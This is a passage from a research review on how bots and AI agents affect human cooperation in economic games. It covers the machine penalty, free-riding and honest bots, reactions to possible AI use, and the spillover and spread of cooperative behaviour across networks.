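Members of a group with a fixed target have a different reason to respond to free-riders. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) used a collective-risk game in which six players with 40 units each must give 120 in total. Huynh and colleagues later gave the same game to AI models. Each group had three people and three bots. If it missed the target, it had a 90 percent risk of losing everything. Earlier participants had programmed the bots to play for them, and the researchers chose bots from groups that had reached the target. People saw every player's contribution but did not know which players were bots.

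Eleven of the 16 mixed groups (69 percent) reached the target, compared with eight of the 12 all-human groups (67 percent). This is weak evidence that mixed and all-human groups do equally well. With so few groups, the true difference could be more than 30 percentage points in either direction, and the all-human groups came from an earlier experiment.

The bots were also not designed to be selfish. If they had never given anything, the result would probably have been very different. In this game, people have a financial reason to make up for one or two free-riding agents but not for three. With one free-rider, the other five players can still reach the target by giving 24 units each and keeping 16. With two, the other four must give 30 each and keep 10, which is still better than the average of 4 units each would have left after giving nothing and failing. With three, the remaining players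 must give all 40 units and keep nothing.

In mixed groups that reached the target, people gave the maximum of 4 units more often after the second round than people in successful all-human groups did, but they also more often gave nothing. The success rate can therefore stay about the same while contributions within groups become less equal.

People often misjudged how much the bots had given. In the five mixed groups that failed, 12 of the 15 people thought humans had contributed more, although the bots had given slightly more. In the successful groups, about half thought so, although the bots had given about 8 percent more than the people. Fernández Domingos and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to blame artificial players for failure. If so, an agent could damage trust in a group without being selfish. But the researchers asked only after the game, so the answers don't show that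 this belief affected contributions.

### When honest bots make people less honest

In another experiment, more cooperative bots made people less cooperative. *Stigmergic influence of simple bots on human cooperation in digital environments* (2026) tested how people respond to other players' ratings. Five players searched a grid of 225 cells with hidden values. In each of 20 rounds, they opened three cells and rated each from zero to five stars. The grid then showed, by colour, which cells had received the most stars. Players competed for higher payments, and their scores depended on the values of the cells they opened, not on how honestly they rated them.

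An honest rating contributes to the group by helping others find valuable cells. A player can mislead the others by giving many stars to poor cells. In each mixed group, one person unknowingly played with four bots, which rated cells honestly, misleadingly or without regard to their value. The experiment included 115 people in these groups and 70 in all-human ones.

People earned more when more of the bots were honest. The average score was 56 percent of the maximum with four honest bots and 31 percent with four misleading ones, compared with 40 percent in all-human groups. But as the number of honest bots rose, more people gave misleading ratings. They could use the bots' reliable information while hiding what they had found. When most bots were misleading, people were more likely to rate cells honestly or in a way that revealed nothing.

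This is the opposite of conditional cooperation, and the game's incentives probably explain it. Even if nobody else's ratings are reliable, a player's own honest ratings help that player find good cells again. Honesty therefore has a private benefit, whereas a player who gives a token in a public goods game always gets back less than they gave. The pattern resembles the snowdrift game, in which people do more of the work when they can't rely on others to do it.

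Exploitation can't explain all the results. People were most likely to rate honestly when they played with bots optimised for high group scores. These bots were also informative, but they rated only cells worth more than 50 points and kept returning to the best ones. The clearer map they produced may have affected people differently from the ratings of ordinary honest bots. Each bot condition had only 10 to 20 people, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the result for any one condition.

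### An AI teammate that outperforms people

Bots can also reduce people's effort without withholding anything. Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025), in *Super Mario Meets AI*, had teams of two collect recipe ingredients in a video game. Two teams shared a screen and had to avoid bumping into each other. After six of the 12 rounds, the game's built-in AI player replaced one member of some teams. Playing alone, the AI collected an average of 7.5 ingredients per round and people collected 6.4, according to *When AI Teammates Come on Board* (2024), a Harvard Business Review interview with Kogut.

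Teams with the AI nevertheless collected 8 percent fewer ingredients in the first round after the change than teams that had kept both members. The gap halved over the next four rounds and disappeared in the last. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that people trusted their teams less and put in less effort. According to Columbia Business School's *Understanding How AI Affects Team Performance*, people were also worse at anticipating each other's movements and bumped into one another more often. Performance fell most in low- and medium-skilled teams and did not fall in highly skilled ones.

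Some of these losses probably came from disrupted coordination, which has no equivalent in a game where players only choose how many tokens to give. They can't have come from imitating a free-rider, because the AI did more than its share. The comparison teams kept their original members, so the figures don't show how much of the initial drop would also have happened with a new human teammate.

All-human teams that shared a screen with an AI also did worse in the first round after the change. Kogut calls this a spillover effect and sees it as evidence that the AI caused more than ordinary disruption. But these teams also had to move around an unfamiliar player, and a new person might have caused them similar trouble. The effect also wasn't a spillover to new partners, because these players were still in the same game as the AI.

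### Which differences in design could matter

| Experiment | Bots among the other players | What people saw | Selfish bots | All-human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutzner and colleagues | 1 of 3 | Group total | In a third of conditions | No |
| Suri and Watts | Usually 1 of 5 | Each neighbour's contribution | In some games | Yes |
| Fernández Domingos and colleagues | 3 of 5 | Each player's contribution | Not by design | Yes, from an earlier experiment |
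| *Stigmergic influence of simple bots on human cooperation in digital environments* | 4 of 4 | Combined ratings | Misleading bots in some conditions | Yes |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | One teammate replaced | Players' movements on screen | No | Yes |

The most plausible reason why Suri and Watts found an effect of free-riding bots and Mutzner and colleagues did not is that the experiments differed in whether people saw individual contributions or only the total. The games were otherwise similar, with ten rounds, fixed partners and nearly the same return on each token. But the experiments also differed in size, analysis and participants, and many of Suri and Watts's participants had played their game before. A cleaner test would use the same free-riding bot in every group and randomly vary whether people saw individual contributions.

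In the rating game, people responded to the bots even though they saw only the combined stars, so visibility can't explain their response. All four of the other players were bots, so the bots largely determined how useful the information was. People also had an immediate reason to care, because reliable ratings led them to more valuable cells. In a public goods game, by contrast, a higher total contribution raises everyone's earnings but doesn't make it more profitable for a player to give another token.

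How people respond to a selfish agent also depends on the task. Free-riding leads people to give less when they match others' contributions, but it can lead them to give more when the group has a fixed target that the other members can still reach. In the software library from the opening example, a free-riding agent might have little effect on urgent security repairs, which any one firm has reason to make if nobody else will, but gradually reduce the time firms spend on routine maintenance.

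## How people respond to knowing that AI is involved

A selfish agent can lower people's contributions by withholding its own. But people may also give less because they know that AI is involved and expect it to be selfish. In the software example, the other three firms might cut their hours as soon as they heard about the fourth firm's agent, before seeing whether it submitted any fixes. Even a generous agent could therefore do some of the same damage as a free-riding one.

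### When others may be using AI

*Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI* (Atella-Suri and Kube, 2026) tested this with 241 people from the University of Bonn's participant pool. They played the same four-player, 20-token game as in the Zurich experiments, but only once and online. The groups contained no bots, and people made all the final decisions.

The researchers told 81 participants that nobody in their group was allowed to use AI. They told another 80 that they could not use it themselves but that some of the other members might. This was true, because a third set of participants was allowed to use AI.

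People gave an average of 9.53 tokens when nobody could use AI and 7.39 when others might use it, a fall of 22 percent. The paper's figure of 29 percent comes from dividing the difference by the lower average. The fall was statistically significant in the planned one-sided test, but contributions varied widely. A 95 percent confidence interval for the fall, calculated from the reported averages and standard deviations, runs from just below zero to about 4.4 tokens.

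The same people then played a weakest-link game, in which a group does only as well as its least committed member. Each player had 20 hours to divide between a private project and a shared one:

payoff = 20 − own hours + 1.6 × lowest hours given by any member

If everyone gives 20 hours, each player ends with 32. If three members give 20 and one gives nothing, the three end with nothing and the fourth keeps 20. Nobody gains by giving less than the others, unlike in the public goods game, so the difficulty is predicting what they will do. A player who gives an extra hour gains 0.6 if each of the other three gives at least as many hours, and loses 1 if any of them doesn't. The extra hour is worth giving only if the player is more than 62.5 percent sure that all three will match it. If the three choose independently, the player must be about 85 percent sure of each.

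People gave 10.4 hours when others might use AI, compared with 12.62 when nobody could, a fall of about 18 percent. (The paper reports 21 percent because it again divides by the lower figure.) Atella-Suri and Kube had expected AI to help, because an AI that analysed the game correctly might steer everyone towards 20 hours. But participants didn't know which AI tools the others might use or what advice they would get, and even a little extra doubt about each groupmate makes a high contribution risky in this game.

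That doubt was reasonable. The researchers asked two chatbots for advice 100 times on each game. ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended giving nothing in 95 of its answers about the public goods game and 81 of its answers about the weakest-link game. Gemini 3 Fast recommended giving everything in 54 of its answers about the public goods game and 95 of its answers about the weakest-link game.

### What changed in people's expectations

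After choosing, participants reported what they expected others to give, what they themselves considered appropriate, and what they thought others considered appropriate.

| Average answer | Public goods game: nobody can use AI | Public goods game: others might | Weakest-link game: nobody can use AI | Weakest-link game: others might |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own contribution | 9.53 | 7.39 | 12.62 | 10.4 |
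| Expected from others | 7.79 | 7.28 | 11.38 | 9.41 |
| Own view of what is appropriate | 7.26 | 6.47 | 10.98 | 8.85 |
| Others' view of what is appropriate | 8.64 | 6.61 | 10.05 | 9.03 |

In the public goods game, people's average estimate of what others would give fell by only half a token, which could easily be chance. If they had adjusted their contributions to this estimate as people did in Fischbacher and Gächter's ten-round games, they would have given about 0.4 tokens less, but they gave 2.1 less. Expecting others to be selfish therefore seems to explain only a small part of the fall in contributions, although the measurement is so imprecise that expectations could have fallen by 2 tokens.

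The clearest change was in the contribution people thought others considered appropriate, which is close to Bicchieri's normative expectation. It fell by about 2 tokens, and it is the only one of the six differences in beliefs that would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. People gave 1.7 tokens more than they expected from the others when nobody could use AI, but almost exactly what they expected when others might use it. They may have felt less obliged to give more than their share. But people reported their beliefs after contributing, so some who had given little may have adjusted their answers to justify it.

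People also felt less close to groupmates who might use AI. On a scale from 1 to 11, they rated their closeness at 5.0 on average, compared with 6.2 when nobody could use AI.

Most people were still conditional cooperators when others might be using AI. In contribution tables like those from Zurich, conditional cooperators made up 73 percent of people when nobody could use AI and 80 percent when others might, while free-riders made up 12 and 13 percent. For each extra token the others gave, people raised their own contribution by 0.14 tokens less when AI was possible, though they gave slightly more when the others gave nothing. These estimates imply that people who knew the others had given 8 tokens on average would give only about 0.4 tokens less because of AI. The possibility of AI seems to matter most when people decide without knowing what the others have done.

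The experiment does not show whether AI itself caused the fall. In one condition everyone faced the same ban, while in the other participants faced a ban that might not apply to their groupmates. People may resent a stricter rule whatever it forbids. Giving only some members a calculator or a human adviser would help separate a dislike of AI from a dislike of unequal rules.

### The machine penalty

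Many experiments find that people cooperate less when their partner is itself a machine than when it is a human. This difference is called the machine penalty, and its size depends on the task. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, combined 146 studies in which one person dealt with either a human or an equally capable artificial partner. People were less generous to artificial partners, for example when dividing money, by an average of 0.65 standard deviations, which is fairly large. In economic games where both players' choices affected the outcome, the difference was only 0.09 and could have been due to chance.

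A public goods game is more like these economic games than like dividing money. But Zhou and colleagues included only two-party interactions, and Mutzner and colleagues detected no effect of the label in groups of four.

One explanation for the penalty is that people protect themselves because they expect machines to be selfish. If so, the penalty should disappear once a machine has cooperated. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) used a trust game that allows this test. The first player can stop at once, leaving both with 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player, who then knows that the first has risked cooperating, chooses between 70 points each and taking 100 points while the first player gets nothing.

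In the United States, players were willing to rely on an AI agent's cooperation but much less willing to return it. First players trusted AI agents about as often as people, at 78 and 74 percent. Among second players, 75 percent chose the fair split when the first player was human, but only 34 percent did so when it was an AI agent. Second players faced no risk from the agent, because it had already made its move.

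In the trust game, the penalty for AI agents was clearly smaller in Japan than in the United States. As second players, 66 percent of Japanese participants chose the fair split with a human and 56 percent with an AI agent, a difference that could have been chance. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated with both at almost the same rate, 41 and 42 percent, while Americans cooperated with 49 percent of humans and 36 percent of agents. The evidence that the countries differed in this second game was weak, however, and the Japanese sample was too small to rule out a modest penalty. Karpus and colleagues collected the Japanese data in 2021 and the American data earlier, before chatbots became widely used, so attitudes in either country may have changed since.

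### Guilt and empathy

A second explanation is that people feel less guilty about exploiting a machine. After the game, Karpus and colleagues asked people who had exploited a cooperative partner how guilty they felt, on a scale from 0 to 6. Americans averaged 1.5 when the partner was human and 0.7 when it was an AI agent. Japanese participants felt about equally guilty whether the partner was a human or an agent, and averaged 2.5 for agents. This matches the difference in behaviour, but it doesn't prove that guilt held people back, because participants reported their feelings afterwards and the comparison included only those who had exploited someone.

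People also had a good reason to feel less guilty about taking 70 points from a program than from a person, because the program's points benefited nobody. That reason doesn't apply to an agent that works for an owner, since exploiting it costs the owner money.

Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting the machine*, examined that case with agents that played the prisoner's dilemma on behalf of a human. They also asked people what they expected their partner to do, because defecting against a partner you expect to cooperate is exploitation, while defecting against one you expect to defect may only be a way to avoid a loss. People were more likely to exploit an agent than a human, even though the agent's earnings went to a person. People may therefore be treated worse when an agent acts for them than when they act in person.

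In this experiment, people cooperated less with agents in repeated games but not in single games. Karpus and colleagues found that Americans cooperated less with agents in single games too, so repetition can't fully explain when this happens. In repeated games, though, an early reluctance to return an agent's cooperation has time to affect both sides.

Weaker empathy is a related explanation. People may care less about a partner that they think can't feel anything, even if they don't feel guilty or innocent about a particular choice. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that this explanation isn't sufficient. In its experiment, 1,152 people played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, exchanging messages with a new partner before each round. Some partners were LLM agents with a selfish, cooperative or fair persona.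 The fair agents weighed their own interest slightly above the common interest and occasionally broke promises.

People considered fair, selfish and always-cooperating agents all less able to feel than humans, but cooperated with the fair ones about as often as with other people. So people don't always cooperate less with agents they consider less able to feel. They cooperated less with agents that always cooperated, and less still with selfish ones. They may have exploited the agents that always cooperated, since they could defect without the agents retaliating. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* also notes that rewards and punishments can reduce the bias against machines, which suggests that how people treat machines depends partly on whether they face consequences.

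People can also cooperate at similar rates for different reasons. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, found that people cooperated with AI at high rates but didn't develop the trust they showed towards other people. They relied on conditional rules, and their conversations with the AI contained more explicit commitments to a strategy and fewer emotional or social messages. Such people might quickly stop cooperating with an agent that broke the rule, which would be hard to predict from the overall rate of cooperation.

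### Known AI and possible AI

In Bonn, the possibility that AI was involved seemed to lower contributions. If it did, knowing that AI is involved should lower them further. The largest experiment on this question found an effect only when people knew that AI was making the decision.

In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025), Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues had 2,905 people play five two-player games in which ChatGPT could decide for one of the players. That player still received the earnings, so a choice that reduced them hurt a person even when ChatGPT had decided. In the transparent conditions, participants made two choices in each game, one in case the other player decided and one in case ChatGPT did. In the opaque condition, they made a single choice without knowing whether the other player had handed the decision to ChatGPT.

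When people knew that ChatGPT was deciding, 49 percent cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 56 percent when a human was deciding. In a stag hunt, cooperation fell from 76 to 70 percent. In a trust game, the share of first players who chose to trust fell from 74 to 62 percent. Unlike the Americans in the earlier trust game, these participants were less willing to rely on AI. In that earlier game, Karpus and colleagues had told participants that the AI agent was being developed to care about outcomes much as people do, which may have reassured them.

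People who defected in the prisoner's dilemma because they feared exploitation misjudged their partner, since this early version of ChatGPT always cooperated.

In the opaque condition, people behaved as if they were dealing with a human, even though they expected others to delegate to AI. People did in fact delegate 41 percent of decisions. Dvorak and colleagues summarised all the choices in an index of their effect on players' payoffs. The index was 0.69 with a known human, 0.65 when ChatGPT took over at random, and 0.71 when people didn't know which they faced. If people had reduced their cooperation in proportion to the chance of facing ChatGPT, the index should have fallen by about 0.02 to 0.03, and the sample was probably large enough to detect a fall of that size.

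Several differences could reconcile this with the fall in Bonn:

- **Who could use AI.** In Bonn, participants could not use AI while others might. Dvorak and colleagues had everyone play both with and without AI support, so nobody was permanently at a disadvantage.
- **What counted as a human partner.** The Bonn comparison group knew that AI was forbidden to everyone. Dvorak and colleagues had no such group. Even the choices for a known human came from people who had read about ChatGPT and were also choosing how to treat it. If the presence of AI made people less cooperative in general, it could have lowered both sides of the comparison and gone unnoticed.
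- **How people chose.** Making separate choices for a human and for ChatGPT draws attention to the difference and may encourage people to treat the two differently. A single choice under uncertainty does not.
- **How many others there were.** With three groupmates, each as likely to use AI as people were to delegate to ChatGPT, the chance that at least one does so is about 80 percent, compared with 41 percent for a single partner. This matters most in the weakest-link game, where one low contribution is enough to hurt everyone.

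The unequal ban and the lack of an AI-free comparison seem the most important, because either could produce the conflicting results even if people in both experiments felt the same about AI. Chance is also a serious possibility, since the Bonn comparison involved only 161 people and its effect was barely significant. The experiments also took place in different countries and at different times. Dvorak and colleagues used a January 2023 version of ChatGPT, while the Bonn participants played in April 2026, when they probably had much more experience with AI.

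A direct test would use one game and randomly vary whether the others might use AI and whether the participant has the same access. If contributions fell only when access was unequal, fairness would be the main explanation for the Bonn result. If they also fell when access was equal, people would be reacting to AI itself.

### Separating the label from the conduct

These reactions make it harder to measure the harm done by a selfish agent. Suppose people each give 9.5 tokens in an all-human group and 6 in a group with a free-riding agent that they know to be an AI. The agent's selfishness may explain only part of this 3.5-token fall. If people would have given 7.4 tokens with an AI that contributed as much as a typical person, knowing that the agent is an AI accounts for 2.1 tokens of the fall and its free-riding for 1.4. To separate the two effects, a researcher needs to compare four kinds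 of group, in which one member is either an ordinary contributor or a free-rider and is labelled either human or AI.

All four are necessary because the label may change how people respond to the conduct. People might react less strongly to a free-riding AI if they don't hold it responsible. Zhou and colleagues found that people generally assigned less responsibility to artificial partners, though mainly in studies where participants imagined an interaction instead of taking part in one. Alternatively, people might react more strongly if the AI's free-riding confirmed their suspicions. Adding up a label effect and a conduct effect from separate experiments would miss both possibilities.

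A bot's behaviour and people's knowledge that it is a bot can have opposite effects on cooperation. In an experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, described in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a human or a bot and were told, truthfully or falsely, which it was. The bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but this advantage disappeared when people learned they were playing with a bot, so an experiment that tested only labelled bots would have missed it.

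An AI agent's behavior can also affect cooperation when people don't know that it is an AI. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment without telling people whether their partners were human, and the main results stayed the same. The low cooperation with selfish agents therefore can't have come only from knowing that they were machines.

In a repeated game, timing is another way to separate the effect of the label from the effect of the agent's conduct. Before the first round, people know the label but haven't seen anyone play, so any difference in their first contributions must come from what they have been told. An agent's withholding can affect them only after they see the first result. How long the initial difference lasts depends on how people respond to each other. If they follow the average Zurich schedule, a gap of 2.14 tokens in the first round shrinks to 0.91 in the second and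 0.39 in the third. If they match each other's contributions exactly, the gap never closes. An average over ten rounds could therefore hide the label's effect in a group where the gap fades. In a group where it persists, the average could make a passing suspicion from before the first round look like lasting damage done by the agent.

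## How behaviour learned from an agent spreads to other people

People may carry what they learned from an agent into groups that it never joined. Suppose a programmer at one of the three firms in the software example works for months alongside the fourth firm's free-riding agent, then joins a new project with people who have never dealt with an AI agent. If she puts fewer hours into the new project because of that experience, that is spillover. If her new colleagues respond by giving less to their other projects, her behaviour has begun to spread from person to person.

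Spillover harms only people who meet someone the agent has influenced, while a chain could reach people many steps away from the agent. *The Social Contagion of Generosity* describes one such chain, which began in 2012 when a customer at a Winnipeg drive-through paid for the next customer's coffee. That customer paid for the next stranger, and the following 226 customers did the same. This example doesn't show how common chains are, because those that end with the second customer don't get reported.

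### Playing with a person after playing with a bot

Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, tested for spillover in two experiments with 4,171 people in the United States. Participants played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with one partner, then ten with another. The researchers told each participant either that the first partner was a bot or that it was a human. In fact it was always a program, which cooperated every time, defected every time, chose at random, or played tit for tat, cooperating first and then copying the participant's previous choice. The second partner was nearly always a real participant, and everyone knew they were playing with a person.

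The results are odds ratios. The odds of cooperating are the chance that someone cooperates divided by the chance that they don't, and an odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's. If 60 percent of people in one group cooperate, their odds are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If a second group has an odds ratio of 0.5 relative to the first, its odds are 0.75, so about 43 percent of its members cooperate, not 30 percent.

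The table shows how people's first partner affected their cooperation with their second. The last three rows compare them with people whose first partner chose at random.

| First partner | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled a bot instead of a human | 0.48, and the gap widened | 0.74 |
| Played tit for tat | 3.11 | 1.93, fading by round 5 |
| Always cooperated | 1.86 | 1.60, fading by round 3 |
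| Always defected | Similar at first, lower from round 3 | Similar at first, lower from round 4 |

People who thought they had played with a bot cooperated less with the next person, whatever the bot had done. If 60 percent would have cooperated after a human partner, the two studies' ratios imply that 42 percent would have cooperated after a bot in the first study and 53 percent in the second. The actual shares probably differed by less, because the ratios come from a model that compares people with the same underlying tendency to cooperate.

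The first partner's behaviour also affected cooperation in the second game, and Harrell and Traeger found no sign that this effect was stronger after bots than after supposed humans. The effects of label and behaviour therefore seem to be additive. Suppose 60 percent of people cooperate at the start of the second game after playing with a supposed human who used tit for tat. The second study's ratios then imply 53 percent after a tit-for-tat bot, 45 percent after a supposed human who always defected, and 38 percent after a bot that always defected. In this example, defection lowers cooperation by about twice as much as the bot label does.

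In the second study, the benefits of a cooperative first partner faded, while the harm from a defecting one appeared later and lasted. This does not show that selfishness has a stronger lasting effect than cooperation. Both comparisons are with people whose first partner chose at random. Relative to them, people who had met a defector and people who had met a tit-for-tat player became less cooperative at almost the same rate, so the gap between those two groups hardly changed.

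The estimates probably understate the effects because they also control for how often each person cooperated in the first game. Someone who often cooperated with a bot, or with a partner who always defected, is probably more cooperative by nature than someone who cooperated equally often with a friendlier partner, and would tend to treat the next partner well too. This could help explain why people who had met a defector started the second game no less cooperatively than those who had met a random player.

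People cooperated less with bots overall and took advantage of bots that always cooperated. But by round 7 of the first study, they were cooperating more with bots that always defected than with partners that did the same but were presented as human. Harrell and Traeger suggest that people may have been trying to coax the bot into cooperating, or may accept behaviour from a bot that they would not accept from a person.

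### Suspicion and empathy

In the first study, people who had played with a bot might have cooperated less with their next partner because they suspected that partner was also a bot. At the end, they rated their belief that the second partner was a real person 0.29 points lower on a seven-point scale than people whose first partner was supposedly human.

Harrell and Traeger paired people from the same condition in that study. Two people who had each played ten rounds with a defecting bot could therefore meet, play uncooperatively, and conclude that they were facing another bot. This pairing also mixes spillover with something closer to a chain, since each person responds to a partner whom a bot has already influenced. The researchers also assigned conditions to whole sessions of about 50 people, so one unusual session could skew the results for its condition.

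The second study assigned each person to a condition individually and paired people without regard to condition. Suspicion of the second partner no longer differed clearly between people who had started with a bot and people who had started with a supposed human, but cooperation still did. The ratio of 0.74 is therefore the more trustworthy estimate. Some doubt remains because people who had played with an always-defecting bot, the case most relevant to selfish agents, were still more suspicious of their next partner, although accounting for this did not improve the statistical model. People were also asked about their suspicion only after the game, so a partner's uncooperative play could have caused it.

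Harrell and Traeger also tested whether the label lowers cooperation by reducing empathy. Before the first game of the second study, participants rated how compassionate they felt towards their partner and how hard they were trying to see things from the partner's point of view. People expecting a bot scored 0.91 points lower. Each additional point of empathy was associated with 12 percent higher odds of cooperating with the *second* partner. Including empathy in the model moved the label's odds ratio from 0.74 to 0.82, reducing the label's effect by about a third on the log-odds scale.

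This third is uncertain, because the researchers did not randomly vary empathy or measure it before people learned who their partner was. Naturally empathetic people may score higher and also cooperate more with everyone. Harrell and Traeger also mention that people who moved from a bot to a human may have found the change unpredictable, while the others moved from one supposed human to another.

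The experiments took about ten to thirteen minutes on average and used simple bots that could not talk. They show that a bot can affect how someone treats the next person a few minutes later, in the same game, with a single partner. They can't show whether the effect lasts until the next day or occurs in groups. Mutzner and colleagues found no effect of the AI label in the prisoner's dilemma they ran after their group game.

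### Unfair AI and the willingness to punish

People who continue to cooperate may still become less willing to object when others behave selfishly. Zhang, Kyung and colleagues tested this possibility in four experiments, reported in *AI-induced indifference* (*Cognition*, 2025). In the first game, an AI or a human gave participants an unfair share of money or tasks, which they had to accept. In the second, participants could give up some of their own reward to punish a person who had behaved unfairly.

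The table shows how many people chose to punish, based on figures from a conference poster by Zhang and colleagues. The odds ratios, calculated from those figures, compare people treated unfairly by an AI with those treated unfairly by a human.

| Experiment | Participants | Punished after an unfair human | Punished after an unfair AI | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 499 | 18.7% | 11.7% | 0.57 |
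| 2a | 401 | 87.7% | 77.8% | 0.49 |
| 2b | 521 | 84.4% | 74.2% | 0.53 |
| 3 | 1,004 | 77.4% | 64.0% | 0.52 |

Far fewer people punished in the first experiment than in the others, perhaps because only the later experiments included a fair player whom the decision also affected. The odds ratio still hardly changed. It was also similar in experiments 2a and 2b, run a year before and a year after the release of ChatGPT, so the effect does not seem to depend on how familiar people are with AI. In the last experiment, the unfairness in the first game concerned people's time, and the decisions in the second game had real consequences.

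Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect to people blaming the AI less than a human who had done the same thing, which reduced their desire to punish injustice afterwards. This may be why their results differ from those of Harrell and Traeger, who found that defection carried over about equally from bots and supposed humans. Someone can become more cautious after dealing with a selfish partner without blaming anyone, but punishing a wrongdoer usually involves blame.

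This comparison doesn't show that AI made people indifferent, as the name "AI-induced indifference" implies. Everyone in these experiments was first treated unfairly. Unfair AI may have made people more indifferent than usual, or it may have left their willingness to punish unchanged while unfair humans made people angrier and more willing to punish. A group that had received a fair share, or had not played a first game at all, would help to distinguish these explanations.

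### Cascades in reshuffled groups

None of these experiments tracked whether the behaviour spread to a third person. Fowler and Christakis (2009), in *Cooperative Behavior Cascades in Human Social Networks*, tried to track this by reanalysing an earlier public goods experiment by Fehr and Gächter. Its 240 participants played in groups of four. Each player had 20 tokens, and every token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to each group member. They played six rounds of the ordinary game and six in which they could also pay to punish each other. After each round, they saw what every groupmate had given and then moved to a new group, and no two people met twice within a game.

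This reshuffling made it possible to trace indirect connections. If Anna and Ben are in a group in round 1, and Ben and Carla are in a group in round 2, Anna's contribution could affect Carla's in round 3, even though Carla has never met Anna or seen what she gave.

Fowler and Christakis estimated that each extra token from a groupmate led a person to give 0.19 more tokens in the next round, with new partners. Each extra token from a groupmate's earlier groupmate, as in Anna's effect on Carla, was associated with 0.07 more. At the next step, they detected an effect only in the game with punishment, an estimated 0.06 tokens. The effects appeared to last several rounds. Adding them up, the researchers estimated that one extra token in the first round led others to give three more in total, 1.8 from direct groupmates and 1.2 from people one step further away. They estimated that withholding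 a token would reduce giving by the same amount.

The direct effect is consistent with other experiments. In Fischbacher and Gächter's reshuffled groups, an extra token from one groupmate raises the average contribution of a person's three groupmates by a third of a token. The rules Fischbacher and Gächter measured imply that a person who sees this will give about 0.11 tokens more in the next round. The figure of 0.19 should be somewhat higher than this, because Fowler and Christakis estimated what people would give if they could go below zero or above 20 tokens. Someone who already gives nothing can't give less, so actual contributions change less. For the same reason, the total of three tokens is probably too high.

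The effects over longer distances are less convincing. If behaviour passed from one person to the next at a constant rate of 0.19, the effect two steps away would be 0.19 × 0.19, or about 0.04. The estimate of 0.07 is higher, but its confidence interval (0.03 to 0.10) is compatible with 0.04. At three steps in the game with punishment, the same calculation gives 0.18 × 0.18 × 0.18, or about 0.006. The reported estimate is ten times as large, and even the lower end of its interval, 0.02, is more than three times as large, so something besides a simple chain must be contributing.

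### Contagion in fixed networks

A cleaner way to look for a chain of influence is to put a player with a fixed behaviour into a network and see how people at different distances from that player behave. Unlike Fowler and Christakis, Suri and Watts included such players, in the networks described earlier, where people kept the same neighbours throughout.

The games with free-riding bots can't be used to test whether behaviour learned from a bot spreads from person to person. Nearly everyone had a bot as a direct neighbour, and in most of the networks people were also two steps away from the other bots, so no group was exposed only indirectly.

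The 20 games in which always-giving bots were placed in adjacent pairs provide a better test, because some people had a bot as a neighbour while others were two steps from the nearest bot. The people two steps away gave slightly less than people in the same positions in all-human games. Suri and Watts concluded that generosity influences direct neighbours but does not spread through a fixed network.

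This series had no free-riding bots, so it did not test whether selfishness spreads beyond direct neighbours. It also cannot rule out that generosity spreads weakly beyond them. Suppose each bot gave 5 points more than the person it replaced, and people gave 0.19 points more for each extra point a neighbour gave. Each of the bot's neighbours would then give 0.95 points more, and someone with two such neighbours would give only about 0.36 points more out of 10. Suri and Watts note that contributions varied considerably from one game to the next, so a difference of this size could easily go undetected in 20 games.

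### Why the results disagree

Both teams found that people respond to those they meet, but they disagree about what happens beyond direct contact, probably in part because they matched players differently. In the reshuffled game, everyone faced strangers in every round, so what they had just seen was their best evidence of what the next group would do. A free-rider could make them expect less of people in general. Each person also met 18 of the other 23 people in their session over six rounds, which gave behaviour many routes to spread. In a fixed network, people could see what each of their five neighbours gave. A bot two steps away could influence them only by changing the behaviour of someone in between, who was also responding to several other neighbours.

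Seeing the same neighbour give everything for ten rounds might strengthen that neighbour's influence, but it also shows people that they can keep their own points without losing the neighbour's contribution. The temptation to exploit generous players could stop generosity from spreading, and may be why two always-giving neighbours had less effect than one. People can't exploit a bot that never gives, so selfishness could still spread further than generosity in a fixed network.

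The statistical method is probably the main reason for the surprisingly large effect at three steps. The 240 participants played in separate sessions of 24, and people in the same session shared a history. If one session happened to be generous, the contributions of people several steps apart would tend to be similar even if no influence had passed between them. Fowler and Christakis adjusted for each person's earlier contribution and for the round, but this doesn't remove everything that a session had in common.

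People's memory creates another difficulty. Suri and Watts point out that distance in the reshuffled game partly reflects how a person's past behaviour relates to their present behaviour. If Anna makes Ben more generous and he stays that way for three rounds, he can pass her influence on to people he meets much later. This is real influence, but it travels through one person's memory rather than a chain of people.

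Bond (2019), in *Low-cost, high-impact altruistic punishment promotes cooperation cascades in human social networks*, analysed laboratory games as networks and also found that cooperation spread. It spread further and lasted longer when punishment cost little and was effective. To settle the disagreement, researchers would still need to place players who always give and players who free-ride at random in both fixed and reshuffled groups, and compare people one, two and three steps away from them.

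### When people can change their neighbours

Selfish behaviour may also spread differently when people can choose whom they deal with. *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (Jordan, Rand and colleagues, 2013) analysed an online experiment with networks of about 20 people. In each round, a player either cooperated with all neighbours, giving up 50 points per neighbour so that each received 100, or defected against them all. Some networks stayed fixed. In others, 10 or 30 percent of pairs could form or break a link after each round.

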